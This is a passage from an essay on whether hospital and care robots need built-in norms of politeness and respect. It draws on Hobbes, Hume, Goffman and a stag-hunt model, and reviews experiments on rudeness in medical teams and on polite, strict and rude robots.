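Hobbes's argument for the rule about equality works even if people are not equal. People who think they are equal will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace has to grant them those terms. Buss holds that people are owed respect because they have dignity. Hobbes's argument requires only that they insist on respect, so an engineer with no view about human dignity could still accept his conclusion.

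The argument is weaker in a hospital than in a state of nature. Hobbes thought people would not follow these rules unless some power enforced them. Such a power also prevents most of the violence that contempt might otherwise provoke. A patient insulted by a nurse may complain to the management, but she probably won't start a fight. But she can still refuse to cooperate, and that would be enough to make an interaction fail if a robot needs her to stand up or hold out her arm.

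### Pride and the ease of company

Hume agreed that pride causes trouble between people, but he made a milder claim for manners. In *Of greatness of mind*, he argued that people have rules of good breeding to keep their pride from clashing, much as they have rules of property to keep their interests from clashing.

He also described how the clash arises. Nearly everyone overrates himself. When a man shows that he thinks highly of himself, the people around him partly absorb his opinion, even if they believe he is wrong. They then compare themselves with the person he takes himself to be and feel smaller. Our own pride therefore makes other people's pride unpleasant. Since hardly anyone can be sure that his high opinion of himself is justified, good breeding forbids everyone to display it, including people with real merit.

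Hume once wrote that society would become "wholly intolerable" if everyone praised himself as frankly as the essayist Montaigne recommended. He usually made a weaker claim about manners, calling them "a kind of lesser morality" that makes company and conversation easier. His claim about justice was much stronger. He held that people cannot survive without associating with each other, and could not associate if they paid no regard to justice.

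Hume also thought that the importance of politeness depends on how people spend their time. Where they spend most of it on visits and conversation, being good company is a large part of personal merit, but where they are busy with work or keep to a small circle, they care more about solid qualities. He reported that the French first ask whether a stranger is polite and witty, while his own countrymen give their highest praise to a "good-natured, sensible fellow". By this reasoning, politeness matters more in a robot that keeps a resident company than in one that delivers linen.

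The sociologist Erving Goffman focused on face rather than pride. According to Ho (1976), he used "face" to mean the respect a person expects in a particular encounter. *On face-work* (Goffman, 1955) describes how people defend their own face and protect each other's, which Goffman thought people in all societies do. For example, a nurse who notices that a patient has forgotten her name might mention it in passing so that he doesn't have to ask. Both of them benefit, because his embarrassment would make the rest of the conversation awkward for her too.

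Goffman also described what people do after a slight. Someone draws attention to the offense, the offender apologizes or explains, the injured person accepts this, and the offender shows gratitude before the conversation continues. If people can repair most slights this way, a single slight will rarely end an interaction. But the repair is itself a form of politeness, so an encounter is much more fragile if nobody in it would ever apologize. Apologizing promptly may matter more for a robot than knowing etiquette perfectly, because it is bound to make mistakes.

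Slights can add up if nobody makes amends for them. MacLachlan describes someone who has so often been treated rudely that she braces for an interruption when she speaks up, and worries that people will ignore her waves and party invitations. Her interactions continue, but they take more effort and she trusts people less. This looks like the most common effect of rudeness, and it fits the view that interactions would get worse without these norms more closely than the view that they would fail.

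### How a rude society could become less just

Buss thinks that Hume underestimated what manners do for morality. She imagines a society with no conventions of politeness and gives three reasons why its members would become less willing to treat each other justly:

1. People who feel angry and resentful make less effort to avoid harming each other.
2. People who find each other disagreeable keep their distance, and then care less about each other's well-being.
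3. People who never get into the habit of courtesy receive no constant reminder that others deserve it. They therefore don't learn to see people as having a dignity that limits what anyone may do to them.

This argument is separate from her claim that politeness expresses respect, because it concerns the effects of politeness. If it is right, politeness also helps to prevent harm, and a community that gave up politeness would gradually get worse at preventing harm.

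Buss considers the last reason the most important, and she takes it from the philosopher Cora Diamond. According to Diamond, we "build our notion of human beings" through countless small rituals. Children learn that people hold funerals for each other and don't eat each other. They also see adults kill spiders for being unpleasant and hear that people kill unwanted kittens. Buss adds that ordinary manners, such as saying "excuse me" and not staring, teach children that human beings are a kind of creature that deserves such care.

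Of these arguments, this one comes closest to the idea that without respect, nothing would count as social interaction. People who had never learned to see others as persons might still work with them, but perhaps only as a farmer works with an ox.

McPherson, in *Manners and the Moral Life*, uses Buss's argument to defend a remark by a sheriff in Cormac McCarthy's novel *No Country for Old Men*. The sheriff blames an outbreak of extreme violence on the neglect of manners, and says that once people stop saying "Sir" and "Ma'am", the end is near. McPherson thinks this is partly true, because children who never practice courtesy may not come to see other people as limiting what they may do. But he acknowledges that the result might be bad morality instead of anarchy, as in a racist community whose members are courteous only to their own race. Bad morality seems more likely, and history offers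 many examples. It also doesn't support Malle's claim very well, because interactions within the favored group could still go smoothly.

Buss presents her reasons as things that would probably happen rather than as findings, and some are more convincing than others. It is easy to believe that angry people are less careful with each other. Distance could either increase or reduce harm, since people who avoid each other have fewer chances to harm each other. Learning to see people as having dignity presumably takes most of a childhood, so one rude robot on a ward full of adults would hardly affect it, although one in a kindergarten might.

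### A stag hunt

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms helps to explain how a small slight could have a large effect. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she argued that people follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. These conditions resemble prevalence and normative demand in Malle's definition of a norm, except that Malle's terms describe a community rather than what each person believes. A norm can therefore break down merely because people come to doubt that others follow it or expect them to.

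Game theorists study this kind of doubt with a game called the stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose that two nurses, Ana and Ben, have to restock a ward. If they do it together, they finish early, which is worth 4 to each. Either can restock half the ward alone, which is worth 3. If only one turns up to do the job together, that nurse wastes the afternoon and gets 0. In each cell of the table, Ana's payoff comes first.

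| | Ben turns up | Ben works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ana turns up | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ana works alone | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The nurses do best if both turn up. But if Ana expects Ben to work alone, she should work alone too, and the same is true of Ben. If p is the probability that Ben turns up, turning up is worth 4p to Ana on average. Working alone is worth 3 whatever Ben does, so turning up is worthwhile only if p is at least 3/4.

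Suppose Ana puts the probability that Ben will turn up at 0.8. Turning up is worth 3.2 to her, so she does. Then Ben rolls his eyes at something she says, and her estimate falls to 0.6. Turning up is now worth only 2.4, so she works alone. The joint work ends even if Ben intended to turn up. It may not resume, because once each expects the other to work alone, neither gains by turning up alone.

It can be rational for Ana to conclude so much from an eye-roll. If she has had 100 colleagues like Ben, perhaps 20 were rude to her, and 12 of those (60%) were reliable. Of the 80 who were polite, 68 (85%) were reliable. MacLachlan similarly writes that people may take rudeness as a sign that someone will not keep to basic moral norms in future.

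The inference depends on local habits. On a ward where reliable and unreliable nurses roll their eyes equally often, Ana learns nothing from the gesture, and her estimate should stay at 0.8. To judge how much damage a remark could do, a robot would therefore need to know how people in that place usually talk.

The effect of the slight also depends on the payoffs. If restocking alone is worth only 1, for instance because the boxes are too heavy for one person, Ana should turn up whenever p is at least 1/4. The eye-roll then doesn't change what she does. A guarantee can have a similar effect. Suppose restocking alone is worth 3 again, but the hospital credits a nurse whose partner doesn't come, so a failed attempt is worth 2 instead of 0. The threshold is then 1/2, and Ana still turns up after the slight.

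| | Probability needed | Value of turning up before the slight | Value after the slight | Value of working alone | What Ana does after the slight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.75 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3 | Works alone |
| Working alone is hard | 0.25 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1 | Turns up |
| The hospital credits failed attempts | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3 | Turns up |

A slight can end cooperation most easily when people gain only a little by working together. When they need each other badly, they would lose more if cooperation broke down, but it would take a much greater loss of confidence to cause that.

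The example leaves out the unpleasantness of working with a rude person, which could keep Ana away even if her estimate stayed at 0.8. Turning up was worth only 0.2 more to her than working alone, so she would stay away if the unpleasantness lowered the value of turning up by more than 0.2. If working alone were worth 1, the unpleasantness would have to lower that value by more than 2.2.

### Rude people who cooperate

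One objection to Malle's claim is that people often cooperate successfully even when they are rude. MacLachlan gives the example of interrupting someone to warn her that her dinner is about to catch fire. Surgeons and cooks bark orders at their teams. A shopper may buy bread every day from a baker who never says hello. The stag hunt accounts for most of these cases. In an emergency, acting alone is worth very little, so people put up with rudeness. In a market, refunds and contracts protect customers if the seller lets them down, so they have less need to look for signs of good will.

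Interactions can also succeed without respect. People dealt with each other under the humiliating caste code that Buss describes, and the powerful got what they wanted. Hobbes would expect people who consider themselves equals to reject such terms, but they may be too weak to do so. Hume notes that even robbers and pirates need rules of justice among themselves, although they break those rules with everyone else. Interaction within a group may well require its members to show each other some regard, but not to respect everyone.

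A defender of Malle could reply that rude people depend on the courtesy of others. A liar can deceive people only because most people tell the truth, and perhaps a surly baker can stay in business only because his customers remain civil. On this view, individual cases don't refute Malle's claim, which is about what would happen if nobody were polite. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the argument for programming politeness into a robot. If people can still interact despite some rudeness, a hospital full of polite people could probably cope with one rude robot. The argument would become stronger as robots took over more of the work.

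The stag hunt also suggests that success is a poor test of how a robot should behave. Suppose a patient can either let a rude robot help her to the bathroom or wait for a nurse. She might send the robot away during the day, when a nurse is close by, but she accepts its help at night, when the nurse could take an hour. A hospital that counted completed trips would find that the robot did very well at night and might conclude that its manners didn't matter, when the patient had put up with them because she had no good alternative.

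Respect can't rest only on the argument that interactions fail without politeness. If it did, robots would owe the least politeness to the people who depend on them most. A designer who thinks a helpless patient deserves the same courtesy as a healthy visitor needs a reason like Buss's, that the patient is a person too.

### Other norms that pass the same test

The argument also seems to justify too many norms. If a norm belongs in the robot because interaction depends on it, several others have at least as good a claim as politeness. Hobbes put keeping agreements before the rules about accommodation and contempt, because without it agreements are only empty words. He also included gratitude, because nobody would start to help or trust others if he expected to regret it. He required judges to treat both sides equally. Hume added confidentiality, since people would talk much less freely if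 anyone could repeat what they said in private.

In the stag hunt, a broken promise would probably do more damage than an eye-roll. If Ben promised to help last week and never came, Ana's estimate of the chance that he will turn up might drop from 0.8 to 0.2. Turning up would then be worth only 0.8 to her, so she would work alone even if that were worth just 1. Similarly, a patient will soon stop relying on a robot that politely promises her a glass of water and never brings it.

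Malle could answer that respect already covers these norms. Someone who lies to a patient, breaks a promise to her or always serves her last arguably fails to give her the consideration she is due as a person. Reading respect this broadly makes the list more complete but gives programmers a vaguer instruction. A narrow sense of respect, such as not insulting people, leaves out honesty, fairness and promise-keeping, while programmers who use the broad sense still have to write separate rules for all three.

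Malle may not have meant the list to be exact. In a Brown University (2014) interview published the year before the essay, he named "politeness, respect, autonomy" as basic norms that a robot caring for someone's mother would need. Autonomy does not appear in the essay, although respect would include most of it if respect requires a robot to ask for consent and accept a refusal.

Hobbes condensed his laws of nature into one rule, that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. The rule is short enough to build into a robot, but if the robot has no wishes of its own, it could not apply the rule by consulting them. People would have to teach it what they don't want done to them.

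A large study of moral rules offers a different check on the list. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. From the theory they derived seven kinds of cooperative behavior that people everywhere should regard as good. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for passages about these behaviors and noted whether people in the society approved of them. They found approval in 961 of 962 observations. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly, because it showed he was not afraid of others.

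The table compares the seven rules with Malle's three norms.

| Rule | Closest of Malle's norms | What it could mean for a hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Help your family | None | Nothing, since it has no family |
| Help your group | None | Favoring insiders over outsiders |
| Return favors | Politeness, as far as thanks go | Very little, since it needs no favors |
| Be brave | Harm prevention, in a rescue | Risking damage to itself to save a patient |
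| Defer to superiors | Respect for roles | Following a nurse's instructions about pills |
| Divide disputed resources fairly | Respect, if it gives everyone equal weight | Sharing its time fairly among patients |
| Respect other people's property | Respect, in a broad sense | Leaving patients' belongings alone |

None of the seven is a general rule against harm or for politeness. But this is little evidence against Malle's list, because the researchers looked only for behaviors that their theory predicted. The study also measured approval, and people everywhere can approve of a behavior without their interactions depending on it. The study does provide candidate norms that Malle's essay doesn't discuss.

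A robot should not have all seven. A rule to help one's group could worsen the hostility toward outsiders that Malle feared robots would learn. Helping one's family does not apply to a machine, and returning favors hardly does. Fair division is a much better candidate. A robot that serves 30 patients must constantly decide whom to help first, and if it always went to whoever called most often, it could be polite to all of them and still neglect the quiet ones. Respect for property is also a good candidate, since a care robot handles other people's things all day.

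Malle seems to have left norms about property for the robot to learn, since his robot asks the community when its teachers disagree about stealing. If the robot can learn a prohibition on stealing this way, it isn't obvious why it can't learn politeness the same way. The argument that interaction would fail without politeness doesn't explain the difference, because nearly all interactions would also fail if people stole from each other whenever they could.

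### Partners without pride

Hobbes and Hume wrote about people, who compete, distrust each other and take offense. A robot might do none of these things. In the Robohub article, Malle counted it as an advantage that robots would not be selfish or feel anger or envy. If he is right, robots probably don't need politeness for the same reasons people do.

Robots probably don't need to be polite to each other. Hobbes asked why bees and ants can live together without a government. Part of his answer was that they don't compete for honor and that what is good for each is also good for all. Two delivery robots meeting in a corridor are in much the same position. They need a rule about which goes first, but neither will mind if the other doesn't say "excuse me".

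When one of the two is a person, her pride is still involved. Hume thought rudeness displeases us because it shocks our own pride, and this explanation doesn't require the rude party to have any. But his account of how this happens only partly fits robots. He thought we absorb the proud man's firm belief in his own merit, and a robot may have no such belief. He also held that we feel small next to something superior "of the same kind". A nurse who would resent a colleague for boasting about his strength might not mind hearing that a robot can lift 100 kilograms. She would probably mind if it called her slow, because she would then compare herself with other nurses.

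Goffman's account applies more easily to robots. According to a summary of *On Face-Work* (1955), he located face in the flow of events in an encounter, not inside the person. A robot can therefore damage a patient's face through its actions alone. If it asks loudly, in front of her visitors, whether she has wet the bed, she loses standing with them regardless of what is going on inside the machine. The robot has to protect her face, but the protection is not mutual, as it was in Goffman's account, because the robot has no comparable face for her to protect.

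Ana also can't infer the same things from a robot's rudeness as from a colleague's. She could infer from an eye-roll that Ben might not turn up, because rude colleagues had let her down more often. Once she knows that a robot comes whenever someone calls it, she has no reason to infer from its rudeness that it might not come, but a new patient doesn't know its record. Some rudeness in a robot does indicate a fault, however. If it keeps talking when a patient interrupts, it may not be able to hear her, and she would be sensible not to let it take her arm until she knows it will stop when told.

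People and robots also differ in how they should respond when others don't comply. Hobbes warned that anyone who was modest and kept his promises where nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others". People therefore have good reason to make their courtesy conditional, as Bicchieri says they do. A robot with no interests of its own loses nothing by being polite to everyone, including people who are rude to it, but the people it works for may be harmed. If visitors learn that the medication robot always gives up its place in the elevator, they will keep taking it, and the patients upstairs will get their pills late. The robot should keep a polite tone with everyone, but it has to be able to insist on its turn.

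A robot might also fail to learn by observation that it should be polite regardless of what others do. People may give it orders without saying "please", walk in front of it and leave in the middle of its sentences. A robot that learned manners from how people treated it could conclude that nobody on the ward expects courtesy. It would do better to learn from how the staff and patients treat each other, and a built-in norm of politeness could at least lead it to copy that behavior instead.

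## What experiments show about rudeness, politeness and cooperation

Hobbes, Hume and Buss argued from observation and invented cases. Social scientists have since run experiments in which they had people and robots behave badly and recorded what happened. The results help us judge whether interactions break down without politeness and respect or just go less well.

### Garfinkel's breaching experiments

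The sociologist Harold Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) describes exercises in which he had students break ordinary expectations. In one, students asked people to explain commonplace remarks. When an acquaintance said "How are you?", a student asked whether he meant health, money, schoolwork or peace of mind. The man went red and said he was only trying to be polite.

In another exercise, 49 students had to act like lodgers at home for 15 minutes to an hour, using formal address, avoiding personal topics and speaking only when spoken to. Five refused, and four tried without success. In the other homes, relatives were mostly bewildered, embarrassed or angry, and some called the student selfish or impolite.

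The lodgers had been polite by the standards of a boarding house, but their families took offense because formality implied a distance that didn't belong at home. The exercise suggests that interactions suffer when people break the expectations of a particular relationship, whether through rudeness or extra courtesy.

Garfinkel's exercises are limited as evidence because they had no control group and the students who broke the rules also wrote the reports. A student who spoke only in rhyme might have caused the same alarm, so the relatives may have been reacting to strangeness rather than to a lack of consideration. Garfinkel himself called the exercises demonstrations rather than experiments. They do demonstrate well how hard people work to repair an interaction. The relatives demanded explanations and supplied their own, for instance that the student was ill or overworked.

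### Rudeness in neonatal intensive care

*The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (Riskin, Erez and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomized trial with 24 teams of one doctor and two nurses, recruited from four Israeli hospitals. In a simulation, the teams treated a mannequin representing a premature baby with a dangerous bowel disease. Later, a leaking tube put pressure on the baby's heart.

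The teams believed an American expert was watching by webcam. Thirteen teams heard him say he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes into the task, he added that medical staff like those he had observed there wouldn't last a week in his department. The other 11 teams heard neutral remarks. The messages were recorded, and none of them commented on the team's own performance.

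Three judges, who didn't know which teams had heard the insults, watched the videotapes and scored each person from 1 to 5. Diagnosis scores averaged 2.65 with the insults and 3.18 without them. Scores for procedures such as resuscitation averaged 2.77 and 3.26. Each gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a few rude sentences. The groups were about equally good at suspecting an infection, but the teams that heard the insults were much worse at recognizing the pressure on the heart (2.15 against 3.18).

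The judges also rated cooperation by how well each person shared information and how comfortable they seemed asking teammates for help. Both ratings were lower after the insults. In the researchers' statistical model, poorer information sharing accounted for part of the drop in diagnostic performance, and less asking for help accounted for part of the drop in performance on procedures.

The paper's discussion overstates the effect of rudeness. It says rudeness explained 52% of the variation in diagnostic performance and 43% in procedural performance, but those figures come from the model that also includes information-sharing and help-seeking. Rudeness alone explained 10% and 11%. The same judges rated cooperation and performance from the same tapes, so a judge who was impressed by a nurse may have given her higher scores on both.

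The main comparison also treats the 72 participants as independent, although teammates heard the insults together and worked on the same patient. If teammates' diagnosis scores had a correlation of 0.5, the test statistic would fall from 2.8 to about 2.0, just short of the usual two-sided significance threshold for 24 teams. The model of cooperation accounts for teams and still shows an effect. So the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

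It is also unclear whether rudeness caused the damage. GeriPal's *Impact of Rudeness on MedEd Performance*, a post on a blog for clinicians, asks whether something else in the expert's remarks could have done so. He was an authority telling the teams that their country's medicine was poor, which might have hurt them just as much in courteous language. His remarks look more like the contempt that Hobbes warned about than a lapse of etiquette, so the trial may be evidence about respect as much as about politeness.

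The expert was also an outsider whom nobody needed for the task, so the result differs from the stag hunt, in which Ana stops working with Ben because his rudeness makes her doubt him. The nurses cooperated less even though they had learned nothing bad about each other. Riskin and colleagues point to earlier findings that rudeness interferes with working memory, which people need for planning and analysis. If a robot's insults have the same effect, they could harm patients by distracting the staff, even if the robot did its own job perfectly.

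### Later trials, and one that found less

The American College of Cardiology's *Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017) describes a second trial with 39 neonatal teams, in which the rude remarks came from the patient's mother. According to HealthDay's *Care Can Be Compromised When Parents Offend Pediatric Staff*, rudeness again damaged both performance and collaboration. Computer training that made staff less sensitive to hostility protected them, but writing about the episode afterwards did not help. The replication is useful because a worried mother has none of the expert's authority, but it is not independent because the two trials share researchers.

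Katz and colleagues tested how rudeness affects a bystander. Their sample was 76 trainee anesthesiologists, according to the review *Emotions and team communication in the operating room*. Another review, *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice*, describes the scenario. A surgeon was either polite or rude to the nurses, but never rude to the trainee, and then the simulated patient began to bleed internally. Of the trainees with the polite surgeon, 91% passed, compared with 64% of those with the rude one. Those who had seen the rudeness were less likely to reduce the anesthetic, put in another line or order blood.

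A trial by Johnson and colleagues comes closest to a failed replication. *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing* reports that 58 nurses in teams of two to four met either a rude or a neutral actor before a simulated resuscitation. The groups did not differ significantly in their overall resuscitation, teamwork or cognitive scores. However, 66% of the teams that met the rude actor gave two shocks, against protocol, and no control team did. This error could kill a patient. But there were at most 29 teams, and there are many possible mistakes in a resuscitation, so a large difference on one of them is weaker evidence than a difference in the overall score would have been.

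For *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams*, Riskin, Riskin and colleagues (2022) had three judges watch the 2015 videotapes again for signs of groupthink, in which a team agrees too readily, and of the opposite problem, in which it has too many opinions to reach a decision. The insulted teams showed no more of either than the other teams. This doesn't contradict the original finding, because a team can share too little information without becoming conformist or quarrelsome. It suggests that the insults didn't change the basic way the teams made decisions.

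### Polite robots that make mistakes

Experiments with robots have mostly measured what people think of a robot, and less often what they do with it. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether politeness protects a robot's reputation when it makes mistakes. The participants were Hebrew-speaking engineering students in Israel who took part for course credit.

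Thirty students worked with a small robot arm that brought them colored cubes to stack in a set pattern. Another 29 worked with a wheeled robot that drove through three rooms, each containing one letter of a three-letter word. They watched through its camera and filled in the letters. The robot was either polite or strict and either correct or faulty, and each student met all four combinations.

The robots communicated through text on a screen. The polite versions followed Lakoff's three rules (don't impose, give options, be friendly). They introduced themselves with "Shalom!" and let the student choose the next cube or room. The strict versions gave instructions and decided the order, but were not insulting. After each version, students rated their enjoyment, satisfaction and trust from 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

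| | Polite, correct | Strict, correct | Polite, faulty | Strict, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: enjoyment | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Arm: satisfaction | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Arm: trust | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Wheeled robot: enjoyment | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Wheeled robot: satisfaction | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wheeled robot: trust | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Both correct versions of the arm scored significantly higher than both faulty ones on every measure, while politeness made no significant difference between the two correct versions or between the two faulty ones. With the wheeled robot, politeness significantly raised enjoyment and satisfaction when the robot was correct, and the increase in trust narrowly missed significance. Politeness didn't help when the wheeled robot was faulty.

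The strict, correct robot did better than the polite, faulty one in the experiment with the arm but, contrary to the paper's abstract, not in the one with the wheeled robot. The two versions of the wheeled robot had the same median satisfaction and trust, and the polite, faulty version had higher median enjoyment. No difference on any of these three measures was significant.

The faulty versions are also hard to compare because they made different mistakes. The strict arm brought the cubes in an awkward order, while the polite arm asked which color the student wanted and then brought another. The strict wheeled robot visited the rooms in the wrong order, so the student had to unscramble three letters, while the polite one drove to a room the student had not picked. Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have raised expectations that the errors then disappointed, though they call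 this speculative. A simpler explanation is that failing to do what the student asked is a worse fault than doing the task in an inconvenient order.

A faulty robot may also be a ruder one. When asked which version of the arm was the least polite, 50% of the students named the strict, faulty one, but 43% named the polite, faulty one, despite its greeting and thanks. Asking people what they want and then ignoring the answer is hardly polite in the ordinary sense. These students judged the robot's manners partly by what it did, so the experiment couldn't fully separate politeness from competence.

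The two experiments provide little evidence about cooperation itself, because every student completed every task with all four versions of the robot, and the researchers did not report how long the tasks took. The errors and the strict manner did make the work less pleasant.

### Manners or control?

The same problem affects the group's earlier work on table-setting robots. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues reported eight experiments with 203 younger and older adults, some of whom met the robot in person while others watched a video. The experiments compared robots that followed none of Lakoff's rules, only "don't impose", or all three. Participants' enjoyment and satisfaction rose with each step up in politeness. Trust rose when the robot followed "don't impose", but adding the other two rules made no significant difference.

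In these experiments, too, the polite robot was more useful. The arm could set the table with meat or dairy plates, which many Jewish households in Israel keep separate. With no rules, it always brought the dairy plates. With all three rules, it asked which meal the person was having and offered to exchange the plates if she wasn't satisfied. Asking is courteous, and it also makes the robot more likely to bring the right plates.

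In the 2026 study, the students' written comments were also mostly about control. One student wrote that the robot responded to requests in the polite scenarios but acted independently in the others. These comments and the result on trust suggest that people valued being asked more than being greeted. If so, part of what the researchers measured as politeness is close to respect for people's consent.

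Preferences also differed by age. Among the younger adults, 76% liked the most polite robot best and 10% liked the one with no rules best, compared with 49% and 27% of the older adults. This is a problem for designers, because most tests of polite robots use students, while care robots would mostly serve older people.

Lumer and Buschmeier's interviews help to explain why polite words may add little. Sixteen of the 17 interviewees thought a robot's behavior was controlled by others, such as its programmers or the company selling it, and 13 mentioned its lack of feelings. One said the robot wasn't polite, though the people who programmed it might be. Eight expected it to be polite at a constant level, since it never has a bad day. Such courtesy may mean little more to people than a recorded apology does. But talking with the robot could shift these expectations. Of the 11 people who gave a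 clear answer after a short conversation with it, five had changed their minds.

### A rude robot waiter

Being strict is different from being rude, so it takes a different experiment to learn how people react to a robot that insults them. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) used the humanoid robot Pepper as a waiter, controlled by an operator in the next room. Each of 24 students at a Swedish university sat at a table with a researcher who played another customer.

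The students watched four short scenes in which the robot and the other customer were each either polite or rude. The rude robot asked whether the customer was blind and told the pair to clean up after themselves. The rude customer said that the coffee looked like brown water. The students then rated the robot and their own comfort from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Both polite | Polite robot, rude customer | Rude robot, polite customer | Both rude |
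|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot was competent | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.32 | 2.82 |
| Robot was fair | 4.63 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 3.12 |
| Robot's behavior was justifiable | 4.63 | 4.12 | 1.87 | 3.21 |
| Student felt comfortable | 4.21 | 3.17 | 2.88 | 2.38 |

The robot brought the order in every scene, yet students rated it much less competent when it was rude. In the cube experiment the influence ran the other way, and a robot that failed at its job seemed impolite. People apparently don't judge competence and politeness separately. This is partly reasonable for a robot waiter, since courtesy is part of a waiter's job, but it would be less reasonable for a robot that delivers linen.

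Students judged the robot's rudeness more leniently when the customer had been rude first, but even then they rated a polite robot as fairer and felt more comfortable with it. The polite robot did seem less responsive than one that returned the insults (2.95 against 3.57), perhaps because it carried on as if it hadn't heard them. A robot could avoid this by acknowledging the complaint calmly, but the researchers didn't test that.

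The students had studied human–robot interaction and programmed Pepper before, so they may have found its insults more amusing than an ordinary customer would. They were also watching, so the experiment shows how a rude robot affects the mood of a room but not whether customers would stop ordering from one.

### What people do with polite robots

Studies of behavior have produced more mixed results than ratings have. Kaptelinin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more willing to give a polite robot priority at an elevator or let it pass in a crowd. A polite request can therefore help a hospital robot get the small acts of cooperation it needs all day.

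Politeness seems less reliable when a robot is used to get people to do something for their own good. Lee and colleagues (2017) studied compliance with a healthcare robot's advice. According to Kaptelinin and colleagues' summary, people generally complied more when the robot combined polite gestures with direct speech. This fits the earlier worry that a patient could misunderstand an indirect instruction about her pills.

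Rudeness can even improve performance. Rea, Schneider and Kanda (2021) had a humanoid robot encourage people during exercise, either politely or with insults. According to Kumar and colleagues, people disliked the rude robot but worked harder for it, perhaps because they took its remarks as a challenge. Insults may harm physical effort less than diagnosis, because physical effort doesn't require clear thinking or sharing information. A hospital could not recommend the method to physiotherapists on this evidence, because patients who work harder in one session may not return for the next.

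In other experiments, people's opinions of a robot changed without a change in their behavior. A polite robot receptionist made a better impression than a blunt one, but people did no better at getting directions from it. In another experiment, a robot's mistakes made it seem less trustworthy but didn't affect how people performed with it. Ratings of liking or trust are therefore a poor substitute for measuring cooperation.

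Goffman's account of how people repair slights suggests that an apology might help after a robot makes a mistake, even if earlier politeness doesn't excuse it. Experimental results conflict, however. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people responded better to a robot vacuum cleaner that politely acknowledged its malfunction. But Engelhardt, Hansson and Leite (2017) found that a robot made a better impression when it ignored its errors than when it apologized or explained them. Perhaps an apology draws attention to errors that people would otherwise have overlooked. Attentiveness seems a more promising remedy, since Manor and colleagues (2025) found that people lost less trust in an attentive robot when it was wrong.

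### Worse interactions, but few failed ones

These results best fit the weakest reading of Malle's claim, that interactions without politeness and respect continue but go worse. Insulted medical teams made poorer diagnoses but kept treating the patient. Most trainees passed even with a rude surgeon in the room. Students finished their puzzles with a strict robot, and people exercised harder for an offensive one.

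Rudeness can do serious harm without making teamwork impossible. If a few insults lower the share of competent responses to a hemorrhage from 91% to 64%, then 27 more patients in every 100 get inadequate care. A hospital with such figures would have reason to ban rudeness by surgeons or machines.

However, the experiments were not well suited to finding breakdowns in cooperation. Nurses don't stop treating a baby because a stranger has insulted them, even if the baby is a mannequin, and students who came for course credit stay until the end. In stag hunt terms, these people had much to lose by walking away, so a slight was least likely to end their cooperation. A better test would let people choose after each encounter whether to use the robot again, do the task alone or wait for a person. Researchers could then measure how much inconvenience people will accept to avoid a rude robot.

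The robot studies also support ranking reliability above politeness, which Malle's essay doesn't discuss. Bringing the wrong cube hurts a robot more than good manners help it, and bringing the wrong pills on a ward would matter far more. Politeness seems to help most when the robot already works, so it is worth building in, but not as a substitute for reliability.

### Testing respect apart from politeness

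Neither Kumar's group nor Kaptelinin's asked people in their questionnaires whether they felt respected. Research on medical teams has a similar gap, because it tends to define rudeness in terms of respect. *Predictors and triggers of incivility within healthcare teams*, for example, defines incivility as behavior that violates norms of respect without a clear intent to harm. Researchers who use this definition can't find out whether polite disrespect does damage.

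An experiment could separate the effects of polite wording and respect for a refusal by varying them independently. A care robot would offer to help participants stand up, asking half of them "May I help you, please?" and the other half "Stand up now?" When a participant declined, the robot would either accept the refusal or keep reaching for their arm. Researchers would ask whether participants felt respected and record whether they let the robot help the next time.

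Buss's view implies that polite wording should make people feel more respected even when the robot always accepts a refusal. If people care only about control, the wording should make little difference. If the polite robot that ignores refusals does worst, as the polite, faulty arm did on trust, that would suggest that being polite without showing respect is worse than not being polite.

Such an experiment would need to run in several places. The robot studies described here in detail took place in Israel, Sweden and Germany, mostly with students, and Kumar and colleagues mention cultural differences in an earlier study with older adults. The wording would have to change too, since a phrase that sounds courteous in one language may sound cold or servile in another.

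It would also need to last for months. The neonatal simulation took an hour and the waiter study about 45 minutes, whereas a resident may live with a care robot for years. *When Patient Rudeness Impacts Care*, a review, cites Credland and Whitfield's point that minor incivility can accumulate and wear down the morale of hospital staff. Politeness could also become unwelcome over time. One of the people whom Lumer and Buschmeier interviewed expected a robot at home to be "incredibly polite" at first and then to stop, because people who live together don't talk that way. A robot that stayed that polite might offend people, as Garfinkel's lodgers did when their families found their good manners insulting.

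## Which norms to fix and which to learn from people

Garfinkel's student lodgers knew how to be polite, but they followed a lodger's rules in a family home. A robot could make the same mistake in any home or hospital, so it has to find out what the people there expect. Because nobody will give it a complete list, what it can learn depends on what people say and do in front of it.

### Four kinds of evidence

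In 2019 Malle and colleagues divided the evidence for norms into explicit instruction, patterns of behavior, the consequences of behavior, and approval or disapproval.

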